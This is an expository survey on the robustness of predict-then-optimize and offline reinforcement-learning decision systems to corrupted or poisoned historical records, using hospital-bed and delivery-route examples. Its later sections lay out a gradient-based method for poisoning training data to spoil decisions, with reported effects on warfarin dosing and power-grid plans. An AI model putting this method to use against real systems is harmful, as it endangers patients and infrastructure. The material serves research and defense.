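# Robustness of learned decision systems to altered historical data

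## Where historical records enter a learned decision system

A learned decision system fits a model to records of the past and uses that model to choose what to do next. Shops order stock this way, delivery firms pick routes, and hospitals plan beds. A *record* is one stored observation. In the hospital example, it contains the features of a past day (the weekday, the season, arrivals in the emergency department) and the outcome, which is the number of beds that patients needed. The data nearly always include some wrong records, because a clerk mistyped, a sensor drifted or somebody changed an entry on purpose. Researchers who study robustness want to know whether the wrong records change the chosen action, and how much worse the new action is in reality.

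### Three points of entry

Suppose a hospital forecasts each week how many patients will need a bed in the week ahead, and buys overflow beds for the days when its regular wards won't have enough. Spare beds tie up money and nurses, while too few beds mean longer waits, poorer care and more staff burnout, according to *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy*. In *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges*, Parker, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues (2024) built a similar system that uses a forecast of surge demand to work out how many beds to set aside for surge patients and how many incoming patients to send to another hospital. In their test on a hospital group's data from the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, just 32 transfers in 63 days, together with a better allocation of beds, could have cut the need for surge capacity by nearly 90 percent.

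Records first enter the system when the hospital fits its forecasting model to, say, a thousand past days of recorded demand. The fitting procedure adjusts the model until its forecasts are close to the recorded demand, so a wrong record at this stage can distort every forecast the hospital makes until it refits the model.

Historical records enter a second time when the system makes a decision. It reads fresh records, such as today's occupancy and the operations booked for next week, and passes them to the fitted model. A wrong entry at this point spoils one decision or a few, even if the model is sound. Some newer models read a long stretch of history at decision time and infer the pattern from it then, so a wrong old record can spoil a decision without being used to fit the model.

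Records enter a third time when the hospital scores its past decisions against recorded demand. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* did this at two British hospital sites, where the model matched or beat the existing booking system in the three days before surgery. The 90 percent in the COVID-19 example is also such a score. A wrong record at this stage does not change past decisions, but it can make a bad system look good and lead the hospital to keep it.

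The same record is often used at all three points. Tuesday's occupancy count is an input on Wednesday, is used to score the system in spring, and becomes training data the year after. If the same faulty counter supplies both the training and scoring records, the score may well not reveal the fault.

### The computed best action and regret

Write *c* for the quantity that the hospital does not know when it decides (next week's demand), ĉ for its forecast, and f(a, c) for the cost of action *a* when the truth turns out to be *c*. The system picks the action â that minimizes f(a, ĉ). This is the *computed best action*: best according to the model and the records it has. The *truly best action* a⋆ minimizes f(a, c). *Regret* is the difference in real cost between the two:

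Regret = f(â, c) − f(a⋆, c)

Both terms use the true *c*, so regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the two actions are the same, however poor the forecast was. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a choice between two items whose true values are 2.5 and 3. (With values in place of costs, the signs flip.) One forecast is 1.5 and 3, and another is 2.5 and 2. Each is off by 1 on one item, but the first forecast still leads to the better item and zero regret, while the second leads to the worse item and a regret of 0.5.

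Only someone who already knew next week's demand could be sure of choosing a⋆, so even flawless records leave some regret. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) also defines a milder benchmark than a⋆, the action with the lowest expected cost given the features. If the cost is linear in *c*, finding that action takes only the average of *c* for those features. The average alone is not enough to decide how many beds the hospital should buy, because a missing bed usually costs more than an idle one. With either benchmark, the harm from an altered record is the regret with the alteration minus the regret without it.

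### Four ways of learning from records

The hospital's procedure is an example of *predict-then-optimize*, which predicts the unknown quantities of an optimization problem and then solves the problem with those predictions. *Two-stage learning* trains the predictor for accuracy alone, typically by minimizing the average squared error over the N training records, (1/N) Σ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)². *Decision-focused learning* minimizes the average regret instead, (1/N) Σ [f(âᵢ, cᵢ) − f(a⋆ᵢ, cᵢ)].

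A model that fits the data better can lead to worse decisions. Liu gives the example of two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost varies with a feature x such as the weather. A straight line with a good least-squares fit puts the point for switching routes near x = 4, although it should be near x = 1. Another line fits the data worse but puts the switching point in the right place. Decision-focused learning is harder to train, however. In many problems, the chosen action stays the same as the forecast changes, then jumps to another option. Regret therefore provides almost no useful gradient, and practitioners train on a smoother substitute. Decision-focused learning can also need more data than two-stage learning when the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship. Its advantage appears when the model is too simple to do so, as a straight line often is.

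Both methods, as written here, assume that each record shows the whole of *c*. For example, the hospital can use recorded demand to work out what any number of beds would have cost. Often, though, a record shows only the result of the action taken. When the hospital sends a patient to one of three partner hospitals, it learns how that transfer went but not how the other two would have gone. Such problems are called *contextual bandits*. Each record consists of features x, an action a and the reward r for that action only, and the aim is to find a policy π, a rule from features to actions, that maximizes the expected reward E[r(x, π(x))]. Wrong rewards do more harm here when the action is rare in the records, because there are few other records of that action to outweigh them.

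A bandit makes one choice at a time, and the choice has no bearing on the next one. Beds do not work like that, since a patient admitted today still occupies a bed tomorrow. *Offline reinforcement learning* handles such sequences. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the setting as follows. A record is a *transition*: a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The transitions of one episode form a *trajectory*. Some earlier policy, often unknown, produced the dataset, and the learner may not try anything out for itself. It looks for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward,

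J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1}],

where H is the number of steps and γ a discount on later rewards. With H = 1 the problem shrinks to a contextual bandit. Regret takes a slightly different form here. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, use the suboptimality gap, the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. Hindsight plays no part in this measure, and luck in a single episode averages out.

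### Who can alter a record

Any field can be wrong, whether it is a feature or outcome in a forecasting record or a state, action, reward or next state in a transition. The timing of the change also matters, and Liu and colleagues separate interference during data collection from edits to a finished dataset. Interference during collection can affect later records. For example, a false occupancy count on Monday may lead staff to open a ward, and Tuesday's records, though accurate, then come from a hospital with that ward open. Liu and colleagues therefore count this kind of damage in whole trajectories. Edits to a finished dataset affect only the transitions changed, so they count those individually.

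Much of the corruption in historical records is accidental. Each sensor's own calibration error shifts all its readings slightly, and logging software drops or garbles entries. Deliberately altering, inserting or deleting records is called *poisoning*. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) lists states, criminals, corporate competitors and insiders among those who could plausibly do it, and stresses that they need not break into anything if they can leave bad material where a later system will collect it. That concern applies best to models trained on the open web. A bed ledger is not on the open web, so an insider or an outside data supplier seems more likely to poison it.

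People can also change what the records contain without falsifying any of them. If ward managers know that a busy winter brings extra beds the next year, they have a reason to keep patients a day longer. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study systems of this sort, in which the policy changes its own future rewards and transitions, as when a recommender system shapes its users' tastes. The records are accurate but describe behavior that the next policy will change again. The problem is *label drift*, a difference between the outcomes in the training records and those when the decision takes effect.

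Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, argue that analysts should take opposite attitudes to contamination that comes before a decision and a shift that comes after it. The analyst can hope to undo earlier contamination, and so looks for the cleaner data that plausibly lay behind the file. Because a later shift has not yet happened when the decision is made, the analyst prepares for the worst case within some range.

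### Models of corruption

*Corruption* covers any error in the records, random or deliberate. Researchers have to specify what kind of error they allow before they can prove anything about corruption or run an experiment on it.

The mildest choice is *random noise*, which is added without regard to what would hurt the system. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) describes a typical method, which selects 30 percent of the transitions at random and adds a random offset to each state, scaled to the spread of each variable in the dataset. The same experiments include a hostile version that uses the value estimates of an agent already trained on the task to search for the most damaging changes.

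In *Huber contamination*, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each record is bad with probability ε, the *contamination rate*. The data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution and Q can be any distribution. An adversary can make the bad records as extreme as it likes, but their number is random. With a thousand daily records and ε = 0.05, the hospital should expect about 50 bad ones, with a standard deviation of about seven.

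A stronger adversary reads the whole file first and then rewrites any records he likes, up to a share ε. The limit is now fixed at 50 records, but he can pick the 50 busiest days in nearly three years and turn them into quiet ones. Huber's adversary cannot do this, because he only adds bad data and cannot choose which good records disappear. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) places an *oblivious* adversary between the two, who must decide on his changes before he sees the actual data.

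All of these leave most records untouched. The opposite case is a *small bounded change to every record*, which is the natural model for miscalibrated sensors. In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Pittas and Pensia (2024) let every data point move, provided that the average movement in any direction stays below a limit ρ. Such a limit is called a *perturbation budget*; other analyses limit the change to each record separately. This corruption is rather harmless for a simple average, which moves by at most ρ, whereas an adversary who can freely rewrite a single record can move the average by any amount.

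How much the choice of contamination model matters depends on the task. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how to tell which of two known distributions produced the data. It finds that an adversary who can both add and remove data at rate ε is no worse than Huber contamination at rate 2ε, up to a constant factor in the number of samples, and that letting the adversary see the data first is like raising ε only slightly. For testing the mean of a distribution, however, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* reports sharp separations between an oblivious adversary and one who sees the data first. In practice ε has to be guessed, and the hypothesis-testing paper shows that for some pairs of distributions, a slight overestimate multiplies the data needed many times over, while a slight underestimate makes the standard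 robust test no better than a coin toss.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A system can pass every check on its average accuracy and still make dangerous decisions, because accuracy measures treat errors of equal size alike even when their consequences differ. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. A forecast that is five minutes off for the slowest route changes nothing, but the same error on the fastest can send the driver the wrong way. Average regret can also mislead, as another example in the paper shows. Route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise. B has the lower average regret, 3 minutes against 9. But in its worst tenth of cases B takes 30 minutes longer than necessary, compared with 10 for A, so an ambulance service may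 reasonably prefer A. Altered records make such failures worse because rare cases have few records to begin with. If a hospital's altered records show its 50 busiest days as quiet, its average forecast error over the other 950 can be small and it can still run out of beds in January.

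## How a changed record changes the chosen action

Suppose a delivery firm's system chooses between two routes by comparing the average of ten recorded times for each. Route A averages 20 minutes and route B 21, and these are also the true averages, so A is the right choice. If someone changes one of A's records from 19 minutes to 30, A's average rises to 21.1 and the system chooses B. Trips then take a minute longer on average until the firm corrects the record or collects enough new ones to outweigh it.

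The firm can make the same mistake with clean training data. Suppose its forecast for A rises by half a minute for every unit of traffic a roadside sensor reports, while its forecast for B does not depend on the sensor. On a day of ordinary traffic, when the forecast for A should be 20, a reading 3 units too high raises it to 21.5 and the driver takes B. The regret is again 1 minute, but only for trips planned on the faulty reading.

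### Two ways to move a prediction

In both cases the wrong record changed the action by changing a prediction. Write the prediction as ĉ = g(x, θ̂), where x stands for the features that the system reads when it decides and θ̂ for the parameters that it learned from the training records. If the parameters change by Δθ and the features by Δx, then to first order

Δĉ ≈ (∂g/∂θ) Δθ + (∂g/∂x) Δx

Altered training records affect the prediction through the first term, and records altered at decision time affect it through the second. Each derivative is a sensitivity, meaning how far the prediction moves per unit of change. For the firm, the first term was 1.1 minutes after the tampering, and the second was 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 minutes with the faulty sensor.

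Because the forecast is a sum of terms, two errors that are harmless separately can do harm together. Raising one of A's records by 6 minutes brings the forecast to 20.6, and a sensor that reads one unit too high brings it to 20.5. Neither error alone changes the route, but together they bring the forecast to 21.1, which does. A firm that checks its training file and its sensor separately could therefore find each error harmless and still send the driver the wrong way.

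The formula leaves out the product of the two changes. If the tampering also raised the effect of traffic from 0.5 to 0.6 minutes per unit, the 3 extra units would add 1.8 minutes, of which the formula would miss 0.3. This error hardly matters for small alterations but can matter for large ones.

### What one training record does to the model

The sure way to find Δθ is to refit the model with the altered record. Doing this for every record in a large file is slow, so statisticians use an approximation called the *influence function*. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

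The fitting procedure picks the θ̂ that minimizes the average loss over n records, so the average gradient of the loss is zero there. Now give record j a little extra weight w. Its gradient ∇ℓⱼ counts for more, and the average is off zero by w∇ℓⱼ. Moving the parameters by Δθ changes the average gradient by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. The two changes have to cancel, which gives

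Δθ ≈ −w H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

The influence function is −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ, the coefficient of w. Deleting a record means setting w to −1/n. Altering a record is equivalent to deleting the old version and inserting the new one, so Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹(∇ℓ_new − ∇ℓ_old).

The gradient is close to zero for a record that the model fits well and large for one that it fits badly, so outliers can dominate a model. The inverse Hessian reflects what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other records. If nearly all recorded trips took place in dry weather, a single rainy trip can largely determine the model's estimate of the effect of rain, because the other records offer little resistance.

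An average is the simplest case. With loss ½(θ − t)² for a recorded time t, the gradient is θ − t and the Hessian is 1. Raising one of ten recorded times by 11 minutes therefore moves θ̂ by 11/10, exactly the 1.1 minutes above.

Linear regression is nearly as simple. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, split the influence of a record in a least-squares model into its residual (the gap between fitted and recorded outcome) and a measure of how well its features align with those of the current decision. It follows that changing the outcome of record j by η moves the prediction for features x by exactly

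(1/n) (xᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ xⱼ) η

where Σ̂ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training records. If the hospital's only feature is the day of the week, an altered Monday record moves the Monday forecast and no other. So a record that badly distorts some decisions may have no effect on the rest.

The approximation is less reliable for deletions. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear regression, the true change is the estimated change divided by 1 − hⱼ, where hⱼ is the record's *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that grows as its features become more unusual. When a model simply averages ten records, each has a leverage of 0.1, and the estimate captures 90 percent of the true change. For a record with a leverage of 0.9, it captures only 10 percent, so the influence function understates the effect of the records that matter most.

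Koh and Liang compared the estimates with actual retraining, using a model that recognizes handwritten digits. For one misclassified image, they deleted each of the 500 most influential training records in turn, and the predicted changes in the loss closely matched the actual ones. The model was a logistic regression, which suits the theory's assumption of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Neural networks violate this assumption, and although Koh and Liang still found the estimates useful for them, their accuracy is not guaranteed.

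### When the action changes

Whether a changed prediction changes the action depends on the optimization problem. In a *linear program*, linear constraints determine which actions are available, and the cost of an action a is cᵀa, the sum of each item's unit cost times the amount of it the action uses. The available actions form a flat-sided shape, and at least one of its corners is always a best action. For the driver, taking A is the corner (1, 0) and taking B is the corner (0, 1).

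A corner's *optimality cone* is the set of cost vectors for which that corner is best. It is a cone because multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Together the cones cover all possible cost vectors, and neighboring cones meet at flat boundaries where their corners tie. If the predicted and true costs lie in the same cone, they lead to the same action, so there is no regret.

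To find out how close a prediction is to a boundary, start from the computed best corner and look along each edge that leaves it. Write δ for the direction of an edge. The *reduced cost* s = ĉᵀδ is the amount by which the predicted total cost rises per unit step in that direction. The corner remains the best one while no reduced cost is negative. The *decision margin* is the smallest reduced cost once each has been divided by the length of its edge direction:

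margin = min over edges m of s_m / ‖δ_m‖

Without the division, doubling the length of the arrow that describes an edge would double s even though the boundary had not moved. Zhang and colleagues note that the margin is the distance from the prediction to the nearest boundary of the cone, assuming that the program is nondegenerate, which rules out redundant descriptions of the same corner. Liu and colleagues call this margin the *distance to degeneracy* in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023).

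The driver's problem has one edge, from A to B, with direction (−1, 1). Its reduced cost is 21 − 20 = 1 and its length is √2, so the margin is about 0.71. This is the length of the shortest error that produces a tie, which is half a minute too much on A and half a minute too little on B. If only A's forecast is wrong, it must be a full minute too high to produce a tie. An error of five minutes in the same direction on both routes is ten times as long as the margin but doesn't change the choice. An error shorter than the margin therefore never changes the choice, and whether a longer one does depends on its direction.

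The action jumps at the boundary. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, point out that the next corner may lie far from the last one, so a tiny error can produce a very different delivery plan. They smooth the jump by adding a penalty (γ/2)‖a‖² to the predicted cost. If the firm can split its trips between the routes, a penalty with γ = 2 puts 75 percent of them on A with the clean records and 47.5 percent after the tampering. The tampering then adds 0.275 minutes to the average trip instead of 1. The penalty also lengthens the average trip on clean data, from 20 minutes to 20.25.

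### What a changed action costs

A large jump in the action need not mean a large loss. With a linear cost, the regret of the computed best action â against the truly best action a⋆ splits into two terms:

Regret = cᵀâ − cᵀa⋆ = (c − ĉ)ᵀ(â − a⋆) + ĉᵀ(â − a⋆)

The last term is never positive, because â is the cheapest action under ĉ. Drop it, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which uᵀv is at most the length of u times the length of v:

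Regret ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ · ‖â − a⋆‖

Regret is at most the prediction error times the distance between the two actions. The proof relies on the cost being linear but not on the shape of the set of actions, so the bound also applies to yes-or-no choices. In the tampering example, the first term is 1.1 and the second is −0.1, which add up to the regret of 1 minute. The bound is 1.1 × √2, or about 1.56 minutes.

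If a small prediction error flips the choice, the two actions were nearly tied, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. A large error can flip the choice even when one action is much better, which does more harm. If route B's true average had been 30 minutes, it would have taken an increase of more than 100 minutes in a single route A record to flip the choice, which would have added 10 minutes per trip. A plain average would not prevent this, but a simple plausibility check would probably catch the altered record.

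The error in the bound is the whole prediction error, including any that existed before the records were altered. The bound therefore ensures that a small alteration does little harm only if the predictions were already accurate. Suppose the true averages are 20 minutes for A and 30 for B, but an unlucky sample puts A at 29.9 and B at 30. Raising one of A's ten records by 2 minutes lifts A's average to 30.1, which switches the choice to B and adds an average of 10 minutes per trip.

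Over many decisions, small errors often do even less harm than the bound suggests, because they flip only the near-ties. A flip requires a prediction error at least as large as the margin at the true costs, a fact Zhang and colleagues use in their regret bound. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives an example in which the decision is −1 or 1 and the true unit cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If every prediction is 0.1 too low, 5 percent of the decisions flip, with an average regret of 0.1 per flip, so the average regret over all decisions is 0.005. If every prediction is 0.2 too low, 10 percent flip, with an average regret of 0.2 per flip, and the overall average is 0.02. Doubling the error quadruples the regret because it doubles both the number of flips and the average regret per flip. The low regret from small errors depends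 on near-ties being fairly rare and on the errors not being concentrated on the decisions where they do most damage. Deliberate tampering may violate the second condition.

All of this concerns a single decision or many separate ones. In a sequence where each action affects the next state, errors can also accumulate.

### How many altered records it takes

Suppose route A has n records and its average is G minutes below B's. Somebody can alter k of A's records, each by at most ρ minutes. The average then moves by at most kρ/n, so the choice can flip only if

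k > nG/ρ

With ten records, a gap of 1 minute and alterations of up to 11 minutes, an attacker can change the chosen action by altering one record. If alterations above 3 minutes would attract attention, the attacker has to alter four. With a hundred records and alterations of up to 11 minutes, the attacker has to alter ten. More data of the same quality therefore raises the number of records an attacker has to alter but hardly changes the share.

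Random errors shift an average much less than deliberate changes do, because they partly cancel. If every one of a hundred records is off by 11 minutes, up or down with equal chance, the average typically moves by about 1.1 minutes. An adversary can move it that far by altering only ten records by 11 minutes each, all in the same direction.

For a linear program, the altered records change the action if together they make some reduced cost negative. Write Δθⱼ for the change in the parameters that altered record j causes. To first order, the k altered records flip the decision when

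s_m + Σⱼ δ_mᵀ (∂g/∂θ) Δθⱼ < 0 for at least one edge m

where the sum runs over the altered records. (Zhang and colleagues build their *reduced cost influence function* from the same ingredients.) An adversary would look for the edge that takes the fewest records, and would start with those that lower its reduced cost most. The corresponding guarantee is cruder. If no single alteration can move the prediction by more than b/n, then k alterations cannot change the action as long as

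k/n < margin/b

For the driver, with alterations of up to 3 minutes each, this guarantees that two altered records will not change the chosen action, although three would not change it either. The guarantee is conservative because it assumes every error points straight at the nearest boundary. If alterations can be any size, b is infinite and there is no guarantee.

How large b can be depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues show that deleting one record from a linear regression changes any prediction by at most R²r/(nμ(1 − hⱼ)), where R is the largest length of any feature vector, r the largest residual and μ the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂. A decision whose margin exceeds this bound does not change. When the records barely vary in some direction, as with the firm that has almost no trips in the rain, μ is small and the bound may be too large to be useful, even with many records.

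Adding up the effects of deleting single records is itself an approximation, and it can miss the effect of deleting several together. For example, deleting either one of two nearly identical records may do nothing, while deleting both could remove the only evidence on some question.

### Which data determine the best action

Influence functions describe one fitted model. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (*What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, 2025) instead study which data a planner needs to find the best action of a linear program by any method at all. The planner knows the constraints and knows that the true cost vector c lies in a set C. Each record contains the exact answer cᵀq to one question q, such as the cost of one road segment. A dataset is *sufficient* if a single rule maps the answers to the best actions for every c in C. Equivalently, any two cost vectors in C that give the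 same answers must have the same best actions.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the set C is convex and open, meaning that it excludes its own boundary. An edge between two corners is *relevant* if the boundary between the corners' cones passes through C, so that the two corners could tie given what the planner knows. A dataset is sufficient if and only if the direction of every relevant edge is a linear combination of the questions in the dataset.

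The data determine the set of best actions exactly when they cover every relevant edge. To prove this, first suppose that they do not cover some relevant edge. A cost vector on the corresponding boundary can then be shifted slightly in a direction that the data do not show. The shift changes the set of best actions but not the answers, so no rule can be right about both vectors. Conversely, suppose that two cost vectors give the same answers but have different best actions. The answers stay the same along the straight line between them, but the line leaves an optimality cone at some point. The edge corresponding to that boundary is relevant, and the data do not cover it.

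With the two routes, the only edge direction is (−1, 1), so the planner needs to know only the difference between the two times. If prior knowledge rules out a tie, he needs no data. With no prior knowledge and an insufficient dataset, every decision rule can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

Bennouna and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a manager who wants to hire the best 20 of 100 candidates and can roughly predict their value from grades and experience. When the predictions are nearly exact, she needs to interview only 8 candidates, because each of the others is sure to be hired or sure to be rejected. As the predictions get noisier, the number rises to 24, then 31, then 52. With a cap of eight hires per seniority group, the four numbers become 8, 28, 43 and 70. Restricting the permitted choices can therefore require more data, because the cap makes new comparisons matter.

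*Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to problems with yes-or-no variables and to sets C in which the planner already knows some combinations of costs exactly. The planner's prior knowledge and measurements must then together cover what he needs to know. Finding the smallest sufficient dataset is computationally hard in general, but the paper gives fast methods for several common cases.

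The theorem assumes exact answers. When answers are inexact, Bennouna and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit to a sufficient dataset still leads to a best action if the errors are small enough. The allowable error depends on the true costs, which the planner does not know, and can shrink toward zero as those costs approach a tie. The guarantee does not cover large alterations.

A smallest sufficient dataset is a poor defense against tampering. None of its questions is a combination of the others, because the planner could drop any that was. The answers therefore cannot contradict one another, and only prior knowledge can expose a false one. If somebody alters the score from one of the manager's eight interviews, she cannot detect the change from the other seven. She will notice it only if the score is implausible for that candidate's grades and experience. Repeated measurements add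 nothing by the theorem's standard, but they allow her to compare one record with another.

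## Altered training records in systems that predict and then optimize

The influence function estimates the effect of a given change to a given record. An attacker instead starts with the effect he wants and has to find changes that produce it. With hundreds of records, he cannot refit the model for every combination of changes, so researchers write the attack as an optimization problem and use gradients to search for a solution.

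### The attack as a nested problem

Suppose the attacker may change the features of every training record, each by at most ρ. Write zᵢ for the change to record i. He wants to spoil one future decision, which has features x and true costs c. His problem has three levels:

Attack: choose z₁, …, z_N, with every |zᵢ| ≤ ρ, to maximize f(â, c)

Decision: â minimizes f(a, ĉ), where ĉ = g(x, θ̂)

Training: θ̂ minimizes (1/N) Σ ‖g(xᵢ + zᵢ, θ) − cᵢ‖²

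To evaluate a single attack, the attacker has to train a model on the altered records and then solve the decision problem with its prediction. Kinsey, Wong and colleagues (2022) introduced this formulation in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, which they believed was the first study of poisoning in such systems. The attacker can try to cause a particular action or high costs over many decisions. The formulation assumes he knows a lot, including the true costs of the decision he wants to spoil, which a real attacker would usually have to guess.

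### Passing a gradient through the levels

To improve an attack step by step, the attacker needs to know how the final cost responds to a small change z in a record. The chain rule splits this into four factors:

df/dz = (∂f/∂â) · (dâ/dĉ) · (∂ĉ/∂θ̂) · (dθ̂/dz)

The first and third are routine to compute. The other two are harder because â and θ̂ are solutions to optimization problems and usually have no explicit formula.

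Take dθ̂/dz first. For linear regression, the influence function already supplies it. Neural networks do not meet the assumptions behind that formula, so Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, a dissertation that describes the 2022 study in more detail, differentiates the training procedure itself. Each training step computes θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L, where L is the training loss and η the learning rate. Differentiating both sides gives

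dθₜ/dz = dθₜ₋₁/dz − η (∂∇L/∂z + H · dθₜ₋₁/dz)

where H is again the Hessian. The derivative starts at zero, because the initial parameters do not depend on the data, and the attacker updates it alongside the model. This is known as *unrolling* the training.

The delivery firm's forecast for route A is the average of ten recorded times. If the firm finds that average by gradient descent with η = 0.25, the derivative of the forecast with respect to one recorded time is 0.05 after one step, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three, and it approaches the exact value of 0.1 with more steps. An attacker who unrolls only a few steps to save computation therefore underestimates how much a record can change the forecast. Muñoz-González and Lupu (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, reduced the computation in another way, by running training in reverse.

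The remaining factor is dâ/dĉ. In a linear program the action stays at its corner until the prediction crosses a boundary, so this derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Kinsey therefore studies decision problems with a smooth, convex cost. The quadratic penalty from the previous section produces one. With γ = 2, the firm chooses the share p of trips on route A for which

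ĉ_A − ĉ_B + γ(2p − 1) = 0

If ĉ_A rises slightly, p must change to keep the left side at zero. Hence 1 + 2γ · dp/dĉ_A = 0, and dp/dĉ_A = −1/4. This uses the *implicit function theorem*, which lets us differentiate the condition that defines the solution without having a formula for the solution.

Constraints add more conditions. Suppose that the action must satisfy Ma ≤ b, and let ν be the multipliers, which measure how much the cost would fall if each constraint were relaxed a little. Differentiating the optimality conditions then gives two sets of linear equations for the changes in â and ν:

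∇²f · dâ + Mᵀ dν = −(∂∇f/∂ĉ) dĉ

diag(ν) M dâ + diag(Mâ − b) dν = 0

Here ∇ stands for derivatives with respect to the action, and diag(ν) for the matrix with ν on its diagonal.

In the firm's case, adding a minute to one record raises the forecast for A by 0.1 minutes, which lowers A's share of trips by 0.025. Each trip moved from A to B takes a minute longer, so the average trip lengthens by 0.025 minutes. An alteration of 11 minutes therefore lengthens the average trip by 0.275 minutes, the same figure as in the previous section.

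The attacker uses this gradient to move every record a small step in the most harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds ρ, and retrains the model. The attacker repeats these steps until the attack no longer improves.

### The extra cost of attacking decision-focused training

Each round of an attack on a two-stage learner involves training a model and then solving one decision problem. Attacking decision-focused training takes much more computation because its loss depends on the action âᵢ for every training record. Each training step solves N decision problems, one per record, and uses the derivatives dâᵢ/dĉᵢ. The attacker has to differentiate through that step, which requires second derivatives.

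With 750 records, 100 training steps and 100 rounds of attack, attacking the decision-focused learner would require solving 7.5 million decision problems, compared with 100 for the two-stage learner. Small numerical errors in the inner gradients also build up over the training steps, and Kinsey reports that the gradients often vanished or exploded.

### What poisoned regression had already shown

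Earlier work did not include the optimizer. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned linear regressions that predicted house prices, interest rates on loans and patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner for which the predicted dose is practically the action. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and added forged ones, up to 20 percent of the training data. They used a gradient search to choose the forged features and, in most of the strongest attacks, the forged outcomes as well. In the worst case, the average squared error rose to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

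With 20 percent forged records, the dose from one common type of regression changed by at least 93 percent for three quarters of the patients, and by at least 139 percent for half of them. With 8 percent forged records, the dose still changed by about 75 percent or more for half of the patients. A doctor would probably question a dose that had more than doubled, so these figures overstate the danger wherever somebody checks the output. The attack did less damage to the loan model, which already had large errors because its data did not follow a straight line.

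Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defense, TRIM. It fits the model to a random subset of the records, refits it to the records with the smallest residuals, and repeats until the fit stops changing. In their tests, TRIM brought the error to within 1 percent of the clean model's. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse, because the forged records lay within the normal range of the data. On the housing data, one of these methods produced more than three times the error of the undefended model.

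TRIM must be given the number of forged records. If there is one forged record for every five clean ones, the theorem for least squares limits the error on a subset of 80 percent of the clean records to 1.25 times the clean model's average error. It sets no limit for the other 20 percent, which in a hospital could include all the busiest days. The theorem also assumes that the method has found the best possible subset of records to fit, which TRIM's repeated refitting may not do.

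### Attacks on the decision itself

Kinsey and colleagues tested their attacks on artificial decision problems with 250 or 750 training records, and on choosing a portfolio from 50 stocks over 500 time steps. They averaged all results over five random seeds. In the portfolio problem, the attacker altered the raw historical prices, which changed the features, the recorded returns and the estimates of how the stocks move together.

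Attacks computed on a two-stage learner worked well on the artificial problems and also harmed decision-focused learners trained on the same altered records. In the portfolio problem, they often harmed decision-focused learners too, but less consistently. Direct attacks on decision-focused learners succeeded only sometimes, and they took so much computation that Kinsey considers them impractical in many settings. The effect of adding constraints to the decision problem followed no simple pattern.

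Kinsey and colleagues aimed an attack borrowed from computer vision at a network that outputs the action directly, with no optimizer, and hoped that the altered records would also harm the other learners. The attack unrolled only two training steps but averaged the gradients over several partly trained models. It barely harmed the network it targeted, and its effect on the other learners was erratic.

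Altered training data can also cause networks that output the action directly to choose actions that are physically infeasible. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) examined this problem in power grids, where operators regularly decide how much each power station should generate and a trained network can answer faster than a conventional optimizer. The attack altered the recorded electricity demand in the training data and could change each figure by up to 75 percent. Networks of two designs then produced plans that broke the grid's physical limits. A third design, which enforces the limits by construction, never did, but the attack still made its plans worse. The permitted changes were large, although Agah and colleagues argue that operators would have trouble noticing them in the dataset used, where most values were very small.

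### Why a failed attack does not show robustness

The frequent failure of direct attacks on decision-focused learners does not show that these learners are robust, because Kinsey's search must have missed stronger attacks. In the portfolio problem, larger perturbation budgets often led to weaker attacks. But a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the best available attack cannot become weaker. With only five seeds, chance could explain an occasional reversal, but the same thing happened in a third problem, which matched pairs of scientific papers.

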